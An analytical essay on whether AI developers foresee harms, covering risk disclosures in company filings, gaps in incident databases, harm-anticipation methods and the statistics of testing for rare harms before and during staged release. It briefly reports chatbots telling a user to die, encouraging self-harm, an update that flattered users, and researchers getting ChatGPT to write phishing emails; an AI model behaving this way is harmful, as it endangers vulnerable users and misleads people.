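Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of harm before or after.

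Only disclosures made before an incident count as foresight. By that measure the figures fall to 62% for system failures and 1% for harms to society. A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms still matched. So companies were only a little better than chance at disclosing system failures in advance, and far worse than chance at disclosing harms to society.

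A company may have foreseen a harm that it left out of its filings, because it has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares. Alphabet's engineers may have known that a change in rankings would hurt small newspapers, and its lawyers may have left this out because the harm would cost shareholders nothing. Amazon and Apple had rarely disclosed the relevant risk before their AI injured workers or failed customers, perhaps because one such incident makes no visible difference to profits as large as theirs. Internal memos would be better evidence of what a company foresaw, but outsiders usually see those only after a lawsuit or a leak.

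Disclosing a risk doesn't prove that a company foresaw the harm, either. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which is of little use to an engineer. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have got better at anticipating harm, or their lawyers may all have added a standard paragraph about AI after ChatGPT came out. The second explanation seems more likely, because companies seldom appeared to learn from particular incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product or harm involved.

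Company disclosures seem to cover fraud and manipulation better than the model cards do. Companies disclosed this type of risk for 58% of the incidents, though often only after the incidents had happened. Large companies may therefore know about the risk of fraud even if hobbyists on Hugging Face do not write about it. But the study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and X, and OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

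### What incident databases miss

Both comparisons use incident databases as their record of what went wrong, and these databases mostly contain events that journalists wrote about. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people. For example, a reporter would have no event to cover if a teenager gradually stopped seeing her friends because she preferred a chatbot.

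Mengesha and colleagues found a large gap between the recorded and estimated numbers of conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 by multiplying the number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's figure for the share who show signs of suicidal planning, and then by the share of undesirable answers in OpenAI's tests.

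These totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured undesirable answers on deliberately difficult conversations. They are also based on the assumption that every other chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. But even if the estimate for 2025 is a hundred times too high, 40,000 conversations went badly, compared with twelve entries in the database.

The same estimates show why a rising count does not mean that chatbots are getting more dangerous. Conversations about self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the number that went badly rose by two thirds, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Both the number and the share matter, but neither can be calculated from a list of incidents.

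Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that journalists report more incidents when the public is interested in AI, but may stop covering individual failures as the technology becomes routine. Press attention has changed even in aviation, which has much better records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. Official aviation reports have gaps too, as investigators had published a final report on only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023.

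The number of recorded harms also depends heavily on the choice of database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

These biases probably make developers look worse at predicting than they are. News outlets are more likely to report a deepfake scam, which has a victim, a culprit and a sum of money, than a hiring tool that gives older applicants slightly lower scores. Discrimination may therefore cause more than 27% of all harm from AI, and the developers who wrote so much about bias may have been more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers' interest in social and economic harm is even harder to judge, because such harm could be rare or could go unreported.

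Developers have much better data about their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot examine it. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, though not to the public. The figures companies choose to publish have their own bias. If a company doubles the team that looks for scammers, it will ban more accounts, even if the number of scammers hasn't changed.

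### Why a good prediction can look wrong

Suppose two companies each predict that people will use their image tool to undress women in photographs. The first blocks such requests and the second does nothing. A researcher who later checks the predictions against news reports will count the second company's as correct and the first company's as a false alarm, because blocking the requests prevented the harm.

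Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, conclude from this problem that nobody should judge anticipation by whether the forecast came true. They would instead judge how the team searched for harms and what it did about those it found. This standard is fair to careful companies, but it makes learning which search methods work harder. A team could run excellent workshops for years without discovering that they always miss the same kind of harm.

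Companies could recover some of the missing evidence by counting the requests their safeguards block. If a filter blocks 50,000 requests to undress someone in a photo in its first week, the prediction that people would make such requests was right. The count would include some innocent requests, so someone would need to read a sample. The count would also miss people who never tried because they had heard that the tool refuses.

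### Do methods for anticipating harm work?

Kristian Hammond directs CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University. In its *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, he criticises companies for using "we can't anticipate everything" as an excuse for not trying. He recommends studying what went wrong with similar products, asking how the risks would change under a different business model, and having future users write scenarios of good and bad outcomes. This advice is sensible and takes few resources to follow. But there is hardly any evidence on how many later harms these exercises, or more elaborate methods, identify in advance.

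The largest experiment took place in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 of them. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Some researchers thought hard about the task, but they had reason to play down the dangers of work they wanted to publish. They also wrote the statements after the research was finished, too late to change it.

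*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close reading of 300 broader impact statements, found that 24% discussed bias or fairness and 19% privacy, but only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as misinformation. Researchers writing about their own papers had much the same priorities as the developers on Hugging Face. NeurIPS replaced its requirement for these statements with a checklist in 2021, and by 2025 it still asked authors to consider negative impacts but did not require a separate section. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field seldom wrote ethics statements and often failed to engage with the ethics when they did.

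The 2020 statements are well suited to a test because they are public, dated predictions. Researchers could check which of the predicted harms occurred for the papers that later became widely used, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

Other methods ask people who did not build the system to predict its harms. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, wrote 40 short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring, and asked 251 students and ChatGPT which harms might follow. The students mostly gave plausible answers, such as lost opportunities for job applicants and worse health for patients. But each scenario already described what was wrong with the system, which is often the hardest thing to find out in practice. Tantalaki and colleagues also left out harms to society as a whole, which companies almost never disclose.

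The statistics are weak too. Each scenario got about 16 answers. Tantalaki and colleagues checked around 200 combinations of bias type and harm type at a lenient threshold and highlighted 23 links, but chance alone would have produced about ten. They call the results exploratory and describe them as people's perceptions. The exercise could still give a developer ideas, but it does not show that students can predict what a hiring tool will do.

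Katzman and colleagues propose a more complete process, called P-FAGE, with four stages: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. They imagine a US government app that offers a chatbot to military veterans waiting to see a counsellor. In the planning stage, the team decides whom to involve, and it might invite transgender veterans, who could notice that the chatbot handles some subjects badly. The team might also foresee that officials will cite heavy use of the app as a reason to cut in-person counselling, a risk that testing the chatbot's answers alone would not reveal. The team also decides in advance what to do if a user is in danger, such as whether to call the police or follow a plan the veteran has chosen.

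Katzman and colleagues want regulators to hold a developer liable for harm if it skipped a stage of their process or did one badly. This would clarify what "foreseeable" means, but it could also reward paperwork, as Colorado's original law might have done. They base the process on research in other fields and have not tested whether teams that use it prevent more harm.

The premortem is a much quicker exercise from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people such as firefighters make decisions in real conditions. The team imagines that the project has already failed. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and then they share their reasons one at a time until nobody has a new one. People find it easier to criticise a plan when they are told it has failed, and teams in other industries have found risks this way that a project manager would have missed alone. Supporters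 argue that premortems could have revealed problems with crime-prediction software, such as biased police data, but they made this argument after the problems were known.

Developers can also use language models to help foresee harms. AHA! generates examples of how a system might hurt different groups of people, and ExploreGen suggests possible uses and rates their risk under the EU AI Act. Farsight shows developers reports of relevant incidents while they are writing a prompt, and BLIP collects examples of undesirable consequences from online articles.

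The most relevant evidence about such tools comes from *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which presents a program that takes a description of a planned product and ranks past incidents by how well they apply to it. For an email marketing tool, the program found a case in which researchers had got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that only compared the wording of descriptions suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous challenge to a user. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the RiskLens suggestion in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products from the 20 months after the training data ended.

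For the second result, the judge only decided which incident seemed more relevant. Nobody checked whether the new products went on to cause similar harm. The judge, GPT-4o, had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the program may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's preferences, although a human rater agreed with the judge in 43 of 50 cases. The 21 people who tried the tool rated their own risk plans more highly afterwards, but without a control group, we can't tell whether another hour of thinking about the subject would have helped as much.

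Researchers could test the tool by taking 50 widely used products from 2024, giving it only the incidents known at the time, recording the five harms it ranks as most likely for each product, and counting how many had occurred by the end of 2026. They would need to compare the results with a simple rule, such as predicting fraud for every product, which would often be right because fraud is so common. A good tool should beat both this rule and the predictions a few experts could make in an afternoon.

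### Three million conversations to see one harm

Foreseeing a kind of harm doesn't tell a developer how often it will happen, and rare harms are very hard to measure before release. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking essential medication in one conversation in a million. The probability that *n* independent test conversations all miss this is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, this probability has to fall to 5%, which gives

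*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 3,000,000.

As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is three divided by the rate of the harm.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing the harm at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

If an AI product persuades a user to stop taking their medication in one of every million conversations, a billion conversations would produce about a thousand cases. A developer could run 100,000 tests, truthfully report that none showed this harm, and then release the product. Even three million clean tests would not prove it safe, because the true rate could still be just below one in a million.

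Somebody also has to recognise the harm. If a person takes two minutes to read each conversation, reading three million would take 50 people a year. Developers therefore use another AI model to check the results. If that model detects only half of the harmful conversations, the developer needs six million tests.

Correctly predicting where a harm will occur can greatly reduce the testing needed to find it. Suppose a harm occurs in one in a million conversations, and the developer suspects that it occurs only in those about psychiatric medication, which make up one in a thousand. If the developer is right, the rate in those conversations is one in a thousand, and 3,000 tests are enough, 99.9% fewer than would be needed across all conversations. This reduction applies only to harms that somebody has thought of, and nobody knows how often premortems and workshops produce correct guesses, but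 it is still the best practical argument for holding them.

Researchers have also tried to predict rare failures from small samples. For each test question, they estimate the probability of a bad answer, however small, instead of just recording whether one occurred. They then use the pattern among the riskiest questions to predict the highest such probability in a much larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests reliably indicated the risk in the other 70%.

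These are the only methods here that anyone has checked against results the forecaster had not seen, but those results were a model's answers to further test questions, not harm to real people. The forecasts also assume that users will ask the same sort of questions as the testers did. That assumption is reasonable for a routine update to a chatbot with years of past conversations, but much less so for a new product or for a model that people suddenly start to treat as a friend.

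### What this means for staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer first gives a new model to a small share of users and monitors the results. How large that share must be depends on how rare the harm is and how reliably monitoring catches it. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a day and a harm occurs once in a million. If 0.1% of users get the new model for a day, they have a million conversations, and there is a 37% chance that the harm never occurs. If 1% of users get it, the developer can expect about ten cases, but if monitoring catches only one case in ten, the chance of noticing none is again about 37%. Raising the detection rate therefore helps as much as enlarging the trial by the same factor, and it puts fewer people at risk.

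A trial with real users that is just large enough to have a 95% chance of revealing a harm will harm three people on average, however rare the harm is. Three is far better than a thousand, but it is a lot if the harm is death. Developers should therefore look for severe harms in simulated conversations first, then use the staged release to catch what the simulations missed.

Comparing two versions of a model takes even more data. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harm from one to two in a million conversations. Over ten million conversations each, the old version would produce about 10 cases and the new one about 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so a manager who wants to launch could easily dismiss it. With 40 million conversations each, the counts would be about 40 and 80, which is very hard to explain by chance. A company can collect this data by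 keeping a small share of users on the old version for a while after the launch, as long as it counts all conversations as well as the harmful ones.

Detecting slow harms takes long trials as well as large ones. If one user in 100,000 becomes seriously dependent on a chatbot after three months, the developer has to follow about 300,000 people for three months to have a good chance of seeing a single case. OpenAI rolled out its flattering update to everyone in two days. Few companies will hold back a model for three months while their rivals release theirs, so they will mostly have to find these harms after release by following the same users over time, which a developer that publishes its model's weights can't do.
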